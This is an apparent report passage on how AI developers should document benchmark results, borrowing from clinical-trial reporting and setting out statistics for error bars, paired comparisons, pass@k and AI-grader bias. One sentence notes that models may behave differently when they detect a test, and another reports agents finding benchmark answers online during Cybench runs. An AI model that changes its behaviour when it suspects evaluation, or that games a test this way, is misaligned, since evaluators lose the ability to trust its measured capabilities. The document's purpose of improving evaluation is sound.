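*Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that COMPare covered 67 trials. About 87% of them had problems. Together, the trial reports left out 354 outcomes that the researchers had planned to report and added 357 new ones without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial. These counts include minor outcomes as well as primary ones, so many of the switches may have had little effect on a trial's main conclusion. Still, the switches got past the editors and peer reviewers of prestigious journals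 that had publicly committed to the CONSORT checklist.

COMPare could detect the switches only because the original plans were on record. Most AI tests have no such record. Anthropic, for example, may have had sensible reasons for leaving many of its benchmark results out of the public card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A dated public list of planned tests would let readers see whether it made that choice before or after it had the results.

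Some trial registries also hold results. Since 2015, the World Health Organization has asked researchers to post their main results in the trial's registry within 12 months of the study's end, and laws in the United States, Britain and Europe contain similar requirements. The registries store much of their information in fixed fields that a program can read, so nobody has to extract it from prose or measure it on a chart. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, took the phase, funder, safety monitoring and reported deaths of 1,790 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, and matched them to the published reports.

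Trial registration is still incomplete. In 2014, only 78 of 168 leading medical journals told authors they had to register every recent trial. By 2019, 53 of 82 surgical journals required registration in advance. Hopewell and colleagues report that some trials still go unregistered, and that there is strong evidence that many results remain inaccessible despite the growth of registries.

Regulation alone does not seem to improve published articles either. Srinivasan and colleagues found that reports of trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration contained 61.1% of the CONSORT items, compared with 67.4% for other trials. They considered the difference too small to matter in practice, and suggested that regulators and journals make separate and sometimes competing demands on the same researchers.

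### The checklist applied to an AI test

In a benchmark test, the test items correspond to the patients in a clinical trial. The treatment is the model with its scaffold, and the comparison treatment is the model the developer compares it with. Timeouts, refusals and crashes correspond to dropouts. The table below uses these correspondences to apply the main CONSORT items to benchmark tests. STREAM, the checklist used in the 2025 audit of three system cards, includes some of the same requirements for biology and chemistry tests.

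| CONSORT 2025 item | Trial report | Report of an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Registration | Registry, number and date | Dated public entry for each planned test, made before the first run |
| 3. Protocol and analysis plan | Where to find both | Written test plan with the scoring rule and number of runs |
| 4. Data and code | How to obtain each patient's anonymised record and the statistical code | Outcome of every item in every run, with the scoring code |
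| 10. Changes after the start | Important changes and the reasons | Changes to items, settings, grader or scoring rule after the first run, with reasons |
| 12. Eligibility | Which patients could take part | Rules for choosing the items, and any subset used |
| 13. Treatment as planned | Full description for both groups | Model version, scaffold and settings for every model compared |
| 14. Outcomes | Measure, method of combining patients, and date | Definition of a correct answer, number of attempts, and rule for combining them |
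| 21. Missing data | Who counts in each analysis, and how the authors treat gaps | Whether timeouts, refusals and crashes count as wrong, count as right or drop out |
| 22. Participant flow | Patients at each stage, with reasons for losses | Items in the benchmark, attempted, finished and scored, with reasons for losses |
| 24. Treatment as delivered | What patients actually received | Fallback models that answered, safeguards that intervened, and limits that the model reached |
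| 26. Results | Patients analysed, result for each group, and difference with its precision | Items and runs behind each score, and difference between models with its interval |

A developer could fit this information for one benchmark on a single page, except for the scaffold and the data file, which belong in a repository.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Researchers randomise because they usually can't give the same patient both treatments at once to compare them. In a benchmark, every model can attempt every task, so CONSORT's items on random sequences and concealed allocation aren't useful for most AI tests, although it still helps if graders don't know which model wrote an answer. Giving all the models the same tasks allows a better comparison than dividing the tasks randomly among them, because no model can get an easier set by luck.

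This advantage disappears when a developer copies a rival's score from another company's card. The two models may have been tested with different scaffolds, time limits or subsets of the items, and randomization has not balanced these differences. CONSORT has no item for this situation because a trial normally has its own comparison group.

Capability tests also tend to cost much less than clinical trials. Among drug-company trials from 2010 to 2015, the median late-stage trial cost an estimated $21.4 million. ARC Prize's expensive tests of GPT-6 Astra cost less than a fiftieth of that, and many benchmarks cost far less. The low cost makes it realistic for outsiders to rerun tests, but it also lets developers repeat a test until they like the result. Clinical trials can have a similar problem. If researchers check the accumulating data five times and apply the usual 5% threshold each time,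 the chance of a false positive rises to about 19%.

Registration would be easier to cheat for the same reason. A developer can run a benchmark, look at the score and only then register its plan, whereas a drug company can hardly run a large trial in secret, because hospitals and patients would know. A registry for AI tests would work best if someone else held the test items until the developer had filed its plan, or if the developer also had to disclose every earlier run.

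A developer that followed item 4 exactly could ruin the benchmark, because published questions and answers may end up in the next model's training data and raise its score. Clinical trials don't have this problem, since publishing a protocol does not change how later patients respond to the drug. The privacy rules for patient data are only a partial guide, because they protect people, and removing names from a benchmark item does not keep its answer secret. A developer can still publish whether the model got each item right without publishing the item.

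The most serious difference is that a system card has no editor. Trial registration spread after 2004 because researchers needed journals to publish their work, and journals could reject unregistered trials. An AI developer publishes its card on its own website when it chooses, so no one outside the company can hold the card back until a missing denominator is added.

In medicine, a review of 75 studies found that industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research. Estimates of a treatment's effect were exaggerated by about 12% on average when the funder strongly influenced the trial's design, analysis or reporting. For most scores in a system card, the same company funded, designed and ran the test, then wrote up and published the result.

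## The test conditions a score depends on

Just as a trial report describes the treatment, a report on an AI test can list the test conditions so that another team can recreate them. NVIDIA (2025) published such a list for its Llama Nemotron Super model as commands that anyone can run. The temperature is 0.6, and top-p, which limits the model to its more likely next words, is 0.95. The system message, which can hold standing instructions, is empty. The model may write up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and takes each of six benchmarks 16 times.

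A list this short is enough partly because outsiders can download the model. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers has more to explain, because its customers can't see which version is running or what the company has put between them and the model.

### The model and its safeguards

A developer saves many versions of a model during training and may test one but release another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the checklist used in the 2025 audit of three system cards, asks developers to name the version tested for each score and say whether they released it. If they didn't, it asks them to estimate how much the tested and released versions differ in ability.

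Even the right version of a model can perform worse on another company's servers, because some providers reduce how much text the model can take in or store its internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine countries and the European Union advise outside evaluators to record the provider and to compare a small first run with the developer's published score. A large mismatch may mean the setup is faulty. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup until the scores match is no longer checking the developer's figure independently.

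Safeguards can change a score substantially. Refusals may have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on the laboratory test described earlier by up to 27 points. But removing safeguards doesn't always raise a score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safety measures than without them. They suspect that the extra training that makes a model answer everything can also make it less capable. They therefore recommend testing both versions and ask developers to disclose how much refusals affected the result, for instance by counting the refused questions.

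### Prompts, scaffolds and tools

Changing a prompt's wording or layout can change the result even if the meaning stays the same. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompt formatting affects scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from 2021, by 10%. If that means percentage points, the difference is about 16 problems.

Newer models are still sensitive to how instructions are worded. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance, describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents often handled real faults well, such as a server that timed out, but could fail when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

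A prompt may also contain solved examples for the model to imitate, and leaving them out changes the test. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) includes a completed sample card for a small open model, OLMo 2. The model scored 85.1 on a benchmark of school mathematics with eight solved examples in the prompt, and 23.2 on a test of factual knowledge with 15.

Developers have to decide whether to give every model the same prompt. A prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model can do, even if using the same prompt for every model seems fair. The International Network advises evaluators to grade all models in the same way and standardise prompts only as far as the test's purpose requires. A claim about a model's best performance can justify a tailored prompt, but in a comparison the other models need tailored prompts too.

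Tailoring prompts can also inflate a score by luck. In the earlier 500-item benchmark, the model always solves 300 items and has a 50% chance on each of the other 200. If a developer tries 20 equally good prompts, the best run will score about 2.6 points above the true average. The International Network wants evaluators to choose prompts on one set of items and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to choose prompts. That would leave 100 to 150 items here for the final score, raising the standard error of an 80% score from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4.0. Some developers may reasonably prefer a different split, but the card should state whether they kept the two sets separate.

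A prompt can also reveal to a model that it is being tested, and models may behave differently when they detect a test. Evaluators can report the cases where a model writes that it suspects a test, but they can't rule out that it detected one in other cases without writing so.

Scaffolds have produced some of the largest differences. At maximum effort, Astra's scores in ARC Prize's two scaffolds differed by almost 36 points, mainly because of how much the model could remember between steps. A one-line description of the scaffolds could easily omit that detail. If a scaffold is public, a developer can give its name and the exact version of the code. A private scaffold needs a much longer description, and even then an outsider may not be able to rebuild it. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Davidson and colleagues found that tools, scaffolds and step-by-step prompting can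 each raise a model's score to the level of a much larger model.

Scores also depend on the agent's tools, because an agent with internet access can sometimes look up the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, examined records of AI agents working on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. GPT-5 found an answer or a walkthrough online three times, o3 once, and nine other models never. If an agent attempts each challenge once, three such answers account for 7.5 percentage points of its score. NIST gave the models varying numbers of attempts, so the effect on GPT-5's average may have been smaller. NIST also found agents looking up code while working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from past bugs in public software.

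### Effort, token and time limits

Most recent models reason at length before they answer, and the developer can set how much reasoning they do. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points to Astra's score in one of ARC Prize's scaffolds and less than one point in the other. The benefit also varies by subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics, according to the International Network.

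If a token limit cuts a model's reasoning short, the grader marks the item wrong even if the model was close to a solution. *The Setup Shapes the Score*, an article by the evaluation company LayerLens, describes an unnamed study in which changing only the token limit moved a model's accuracy by 70 percentage points. One of the limits was presumably very tight, so the result is better evidence that token limits can matter than of how much they usually do.

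GPT-5.6 Sol's score on browser vulnerabilities, for example, roughly doubled when the model hit fewer limits. Readers could spot such cases if developers reported how many attempts ended at a limit.

Time limits are harder to reproduce than token limits, because a faster server lets the model do more work in the same hour. A developer that sets a time limit should also report how many tokens the model used.

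### Attempts and the choice of a final answer

A developer can count an item as solved if any attempt succeeds, or only if most attempts do. If a model solves an item 60% of the time, then in five attempts it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once and a 68% chance of succeeding at least three times. For an item it solves 40% of the time, the figures are 92% and 32%. Compared with scoring a single attempt, requiring a majority therefore raises the score on items the model usually gets right and lowers it on items it usually gets wrong, while counting any success raises it on both.

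Counting a task as solved when any of several attempts is correct is realistic only if the user can recognise the correct one. A programmer can run five versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a patient given five different diagnoses can't test them this way.

The rule can also give different scores to models with the same average. One model may always solve the same 70% of tasks, while another solves every task seven times out of ten. If any success in five attempts counts, the first model stays at 70% and the second rises to 99.8%. Researchers at Princeton University prefer the first kind of failure, since a customer can identify the tasks that fail and find another way to do them. The second model is more worrying if the ability being tested is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest reporting the highest score as well as the average in such tests, because one harmful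 answer could be enough to cause damage.

### Question formats and missing items

On the virology test described earlier, o1 and o3 tied at 59% when they had to pick one correct answer, but o3 led by 44% to 35% on SecureBio's recommended form, where they had to find every correct answer. The recommended form is harder because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong, so small weaknesses add up. Suppose each question has five statements, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all five right 0.85⁵, or 44%, of the time. A model that is right 81% of the time per statement gets all five right only 35% of the time, so a four-point gap per statement becomes a nine-point gap per question. These per-statement rates are invented to match the published scores, but real differences in knowledge would grow in a similar way.

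Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have reached the point where a better model could no longer score higher. The tie may also be partly due to chance, since a tie on a test of about 300 questions can hide a real gap of several points. The comparison between forms is also inexact, because OpenAI had used an early variant with a slightly different set of questions. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that it was departing from it. OpenAI did explain such a change for ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures in the same card. It had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic.

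Developers also exclude tasks, often for good reasons such as a broken download or a faulty answer key. Suppose a developer excludes 23 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, and the model solves 357 of the remaining 477. Its score is 74.8% on the tasks it ran. On the full benchmark, its score would be 71.4% if it failed all 23 excluded tasks and 76.0% if it solved them all. That range is wide enough to change many rankings.

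Suppose a rival model ran all 500 tasks and solved 365, or 73.0%. It appears to be behind, although it solved eight more tasks. On the 477 tasks that both models ran, the rival may have solved from 342 (71.7%) to 365 (76.5%). Readers can tell which model did better on those tasks only if the developers publish which tasks each model solved.

The reason for excluding tasks matters as much as the number excluded. Tasks that failed because a website was down are probably no harder than the rest. If the 23 tasks ran out of memory because they were unusually long, excluding them removes some of the hardest tasks and inflates the model's score.

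### Graders and their agreement with people

AI graders don't always agree with people or with each other. In MT-Bench, a 2023 conversation benchmark, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences 80% of the time, according to Bordes and colleagues. Claude 2 agreed with GPT-4 75% of the time. Today's graders may agree with people more often, but readers need a measured agreement rate for the grader the developer used.

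The effect of grading errors is simple to calculate. Let p be the share of answers that are really correct, a the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The reported score is then

score = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly would score 78%, and one that answers 40% correctly would score 44%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 34, even though the same grader scored both models.

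A grader and a human expert can agree on most answers by chance. Suppose each accepts 80% of answers. If they chose which ones at random, they would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two actually agree on 80% of answers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report a statistic of this kind and to say whether the comparison covered the whole test or a sample.

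The card should also name the AI model that graded the answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite findings that graders can recognise answers from models in their own family and score them more favourably.

A wrong answer key causes similar problems. When Princeton researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own success. The errors had penalised agents for being confident when they were right.

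### The first o3 score on FrontierMath

Several test conditions often change at once. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have reported a higher score for o3 because it used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems. An earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch AI tested o3 on 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, reported that the public version was a different model, tuned for use in products. OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch AI's, but most people remembered the higher one.

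The change in problems can't explain the whole difference if the larger set included the smaller one. A quarter of the 180 problems is 45. Even if o3 had failed all 110 new problems, 45 correct answers out of 290 would be 15.5%. The rest of the gap must then come from the model, the scaffold, the computing power or chance. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without the settings behind the higher score.

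### What STREAM requires

McCaslin and colleagues based STREAM on shortcomings they saw in recent system cards, and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend beyond chemistry and biology to fields such as hacking.

The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so a test with one type of grader has to meet at most 23. A developer earns half a point for giving the minimum information and a full point for giving the rest as well. The table has one example from each group.

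| Group and number of criteria | Example | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | Sample question | One question and answer, with dangerous parts blacked out | Whether the question is typical of the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of items | Number of items the model faced | Size of the original test and how the developer chose the subset |
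| Model elicitation (3) | Methods for drawing out the model's best performance | Prompting, sampling, tools and scaffold | Detailed account, with resource limits and settings such as temperature |
| Model performance (3) | Uncertainty | Standard error or labelled interval | Number of runs |
| Baseline performance (5) | Human scores | Summary of how people scored | Uncertainty, choice of statistic, and differences between the human and AI tests |
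| Results interpretation (5) | What would have changed the conclusion | Results that would have done so | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

A card must report the temperature and token limit only to earn full credit for elicitation. It can earn half a point while omitting settings that an outsider needs for a rerun. This may not be visible in the total score, so anyone planning a rerun should check the individual criteria.

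STREAM measures the quality of the report, not of the test. A developer that never compared its AI grader with human graders, or that tried only one set of test conditions, can get full credit by admitting this and explaining why. This encourages honesty, but a card with a perfect score could still describe a weak test.

Only information in the card itself counts toward meeting the criteria. A developer that uses a published benchmark must therefore repeat the human scores from the benchmark's paper, not just cite the paper. This saves readers from searching several documents, but it lengthens cards that are already long. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of the criteria, and they provide a three-page template.

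### Five other checklists

Other groups have published checklists since 2025. All cover what a test measures and how the evaluator scored it, but they differ in what a single document describes.

Bordes and colleagues at Meta designed Eval Factsheets to describe the benchmark itself. The 27 questions cover who made the benchmark, where its data came from, how grading works and what its known weaknesses are. Many system cards can refer to one factsheet, which avoids the repetition that STREAM requires. The factsheet cannot record the settings a developer chose for a particular model, so those still have to go in the card.

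An EvalCard, by contrast, describes one model in a compact table that lists each score with its benchmark, metric and type of prompt. (It is unrelated to Evaluation Cards, the database of about 102,000 results.) Dhar and colleagues developed the format after reviewing 68 papers on problems in evaluation reporting. Their sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, leaves the metric blank for six of 11 capability benchmarks, which shows how much can be missing from a developer's published information. Dhar and colleagues also want every developer to name a team that responds when someone challenges a score, and to publish deadlines for its replies.

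*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the evaluators' expertise, who chose and paid them, and what access they had to the model. The paper rates 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.15 for describing the method, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the selection and payment of evaluators. An outsider who tested a model for two days through the public product could easily miss abilities that a month of full access would reveal, so a report that omits access and testing time can make a model look weaker than it is.

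The American guidance, NIST's draft AI 800-2, is voluntary and covers a whole evaluation, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Unlike STREAM, the draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing item-level results alongside averages, and it lists the release of transcripts (full records of what the model did) as an emerging practice. Researchers at Princeton University strongly support releasing transcripts. In τ-bench transcripts, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the agents' most common rule violation, which the final scores would not have revealed. NIST is separately drafting lists of fields for public documentation of models and datasets, which it plans to propose as a formal standard.

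*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out a shorter list of minimum disclosures. It says evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. STREAM has no separate criterion for conflicts, although it requires developers to disclose graders' affiliations. ISED also wants evaluators to publish the prompt and version of any AI grader and explain how much people checked its work. Its principles cover every kind of evaluation, so they are much less specific than STREAM's criteria.

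The International Network's July 2026 guidance has the most practical list of records to keep so that someone else can rerun a test. The list includes the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates and all the model and scoring settings. Evaluators should also save complete logs from both the model and the AI grader, and label each run as a trial, a development run or a final test. The network wrote this for outside evaluators, but developers could keep the same records. The labels would then show how many runs they made before the one they published.

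## How to report the uncertainty of a score

Even an outsider who recreates every test condition will rarely get exactly the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each setup ten times. The best and worst of ten identically configured runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model produce the same output every time. If a new model beats an old one by two points in a single run, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

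A score is uncertain for four reasons:

- another set of items of the same kind would be slightly easier or harder
- the model's answers to the same items vary between runs
- the grader or the answer key is sometimes wrong
- the developer makes choices after seeing results, such as which run to publish

An error bar can cover the first two. It usually leaves out the others, which can be larger.

### The standard error of one score

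Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the basic formulas for language models while working at Anthropic. He treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar items. If a model gets a share p of n items right in one run, the standard error is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many items.

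Repeating the test also helps, but only up to a point. Let V be the variance between items in the model's chance of success, W the average variance between attempts at the same item, and K the number of runs. Then

SE = √((V + W / K) / n)

In the earlier example, where 300 of the 500 items are certain successes and 200 are coin tosses, V is 0.06 and W is 0.10. The standard error is 1.8 points for one run and 1.3 points for the average of five. More runs can't bring it below 1.1 points, because they don't add items.

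The correct way to calculate the standard error for five runs of the same 500 items is to average each item's results over the five runs, find the standard deviation of those 500 averages, and divide it by √500. A developer who instead treats the runs as 2,500 separate answers might report a standard error of 0.8 points, which is too small because attempts at the same item aren't independent.

Item-level results from five runs also give a much better estimate of the standard deviation between runs than the five total scores do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of 100 questions, with every answer decided by a coin toss, and estimated the variance between runs both ways. The estimates from the totals scattered about 22 times as widely as those from the individual answers.

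Lowering the temperature is a poor way to get steadier scores. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behavior and may move the uncertainty from W, the variance between runs on the same question, to V, the variance between questions, which extra runs can't reduce. In one scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the coding model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

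### Items that belong together

These formulas assume that the items are unrelated. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions cover only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may fail every question about it. Miller corrects for this by adding up the deviations within each group of related items before squaring them:

SE = √(sum over groups of (sum of (score − average) within the group)²) / n

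If related items tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations from the mean score add up within each group and the standard error grows. Otherwise, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Correcting for related questions raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's DROP score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. The correction nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. On a third test it added only 10%, so a reader can't guess the size of the correction from the number of questions. A coding benchmark may need the same correction if many of its tasks come from one software project.

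### Small benchmarks

The simple formula fails on small tests. If a model gets all 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small benchmarks with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

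They recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which OpenAI used for some tests in its GPT-6 Astra card. With z = 1.96, it runs from

(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For 80% on 500 items, it is within 0.3 points of the simple interval at both ends.

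The choice of interval method can affect a safety decision. On Astra's 60-question laboratory test, the score was 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, and the expert threshold was 80%. If each question counted once, the simple interval runs from 82.4% to 97.6%, entirely above the threshold, while the Wilson interval runs from 79.9% to 95.3% and just includes it.

The other replacement is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After r right answers and w wrong ones, the model's accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + w, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 out of 20, the interval is again about 84% to 100%. An evaluator can also use these distributions to calculate the probability that one model is better than another. If two models score 80% and 76% on separate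 sets of 500 items, that probability is about 94%.

Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction for related items gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups of related items worked at every test size they tried.

Another common method, the bootstrap, draws many random samples from the observed results and measures how much the average varies. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) strongly advises against using it for fewer than 100 items, because the bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all of Arawjo's simulations. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem.

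### Two models on the same items

A claim that one model beats another needs an interval for the difference, as CONSORT asks of trial reports. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 76%, each in one run of the same 500 items. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(1.79² + 1.91²), or 2.6 points. The difference is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.1, so the models might be equally good.

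However, the scores are not independent, because both models faced the same items. Items that both models solved or both failed don't help to separate them. Let b be the number of items that only A solved and c the number that only B solved. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

SE(A − B) = √(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n)

The table shows two sets of results that would produce the same two scores.

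| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 4.0 ± 2.5 points |
| 310 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 4.0 ± 4.9 points |

A is clearly better in the first row, but its lead in the second could easily be luck. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to get an item right when only one of them did. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then happen about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 90 to 70 about 13%.

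A bar chart would show the same scores and error bars in both cases. From the two scores alone, a reader can tell only that the margin is between 1.7 and 5.8 points. Item-level results for both models are enough to determine it. A developer that has those results can also report the two numbers b and c.

For readers without those numbers, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. Here that would make the margin about 3.5 points, so A's lead would just exceed it. The rule applies when each model gives one answer per question, and Wang checked it only on benchmarks with right and wrong answers.

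Developers gain the most precision by both pairing the results and averaging several runs. To do this, a developer averages each model's results on each item, subtracts one average from the other, and uses the standard deviation of those differences to estimate the uncertainty. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in single runs analysed separately. Wang puts the figure at 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

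The same reasoning shows in advance whether a test is worth running. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between two models and a 5% risk of a false alarm. With one run per model, the smallest gap the test can detect to that standard is 13.2 points. Ten runs per model lower this to 7.5 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6. On similar assumptions but with no variation between runs, detecting a three-point gap takes about 970 questions.

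### The best of ten runs

If run scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and a developer publishes the best of ten runs, the published score can be expected to exceed the model's true average by about 1.5 points. The excess is about 0.6 standard deviations for the best of two runs, 1.2 for five and 1.9 for twenty. In the 500-item example, where the standard deviation between runs is 1.4 points, the best of ten would score about 82.2% for a model whose true average is 80%, and readers could not tell from the error bar that the run had been selected.

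In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, averaged 63.5% over ten runs in one scaffold, and its best run scored 65.0%. Someone who published only that run and compared it with a rival model's average would have inflated Devstral-2's score by 1.5 points.

Choosing the best setting, as OpenAI did with effort levels in its launch tables for Astra, also lets luck raise the score. If six effort levels were equally good, taking the highest of six single runs would add about 1.8 points in the 500-item example. Effort levels usually differ, so luck probably adds less in practice.

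Readers can't correct for selection unless they know how many runs the developer made. A developer can avoid the problem by averaging all its runs. If it wants to report its best setting, it can choose the setting first, run the test again and publish only the new result.

### Why pass@k is a different measure

Choosing the best whole run adds a point or two to a score, but choosing the best attempt at each item can add far more. Developers report the latter openly as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. Single-attempt accuracy is pass@1. Some developers call it mean@4 or avg@4 when they average it over four attempts, which is easy to confuse with pass@4.

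Suppose a developer makes m attempts at an item and c of them succeed. The estimate for that item is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. The benchmark's score is the average over all items. If two of five attempts succeed, there are ten possible pairs of attempts, and three of them contain no success. Pass@2 for that item is therefore 70%, while its single-attempt accuracy is 40%.

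A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For each item, it equals C(c, k) / C(m, k), which is 10% in this example when k = 2. The table gives all three measures for three agents.

| Agent and benchmark | All five attempts succeed | Single attempt | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
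| GPT-6 Astra at low effort, 50 computer-use tasks | 84.0% | 87.2% | 88.0% |

The last row comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how quickly agents operate a computer. Astra solved 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. Four extra attempts added 0.8 points to its score, compared with 18.5 for DeepSWE-preview. A reader therefore can't convert pass@5 to single-attempt accuracy without item-level results.

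*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that the best of four attempts scored higher than the average of the four in all 76 setups tested, including by 19.4 points in one setup on a coding benchmark. The size of the gap is more informative than its direction, because the best attempt can't score below the average.

A steady overall score can also hide unstable results on individual items. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of one model in which the overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But on 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the model passed in some runs and failed in others.

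Developers also change how many attempts go into a score from one card to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic switched between averaging five and ten runs on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That changes the precision of the score but not what it measures. OpenAI made a more serious change on AIME, a mathematics competition, because it affected what the score measures. OpenAI had o1 choose its final answer by majority vote among 64 attempts, and o3 among eight.

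### When the grader or the answer key is wrong

More items and runs narrow the interval around a score, but they don't correct a grader's bias. If an AI grader gives too much credit, a larger test makes the estimate more precise but leaves it too high.

A developer can estimate an AI grader's bias by having people grade a random sample of the answers. Suppose the AI grader accepts 82% of 500 answers. People grade a random 100 of those answers and find that the AI grader wrongly accepted six and wrongly rejected two, so it overstates the score by about 4 points. The corrected score is 78%, with a 95% interval of about ±6 points. The uncorrected interval of 82% ± 3.4 points is narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty in the bias estimate, and it doesn't contain the corrected score. Using only the 100 human grades would give an interval of about ±8 points, so including the AI grades still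 makes the estimate more precise.

This correction is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo has adapted to common statistical tests. His software needs at least 15 human grades, and these must come from a random sample because a sample chosen for convenience could hide the bias.

Many evaluators report that their AI grader agrees closely with people and then use its grades uncorrected. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which neither option was better, so any difference found was false. On five-point ratings, biased graders produced the most false differences at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". The problem disappeared only above 0.99. False differences probably peaked at such high agreement because a very consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a slight preference for one model looks significant. For right-or-wrong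 grading, higher agreement reduced false differences but didn't eliminate them.

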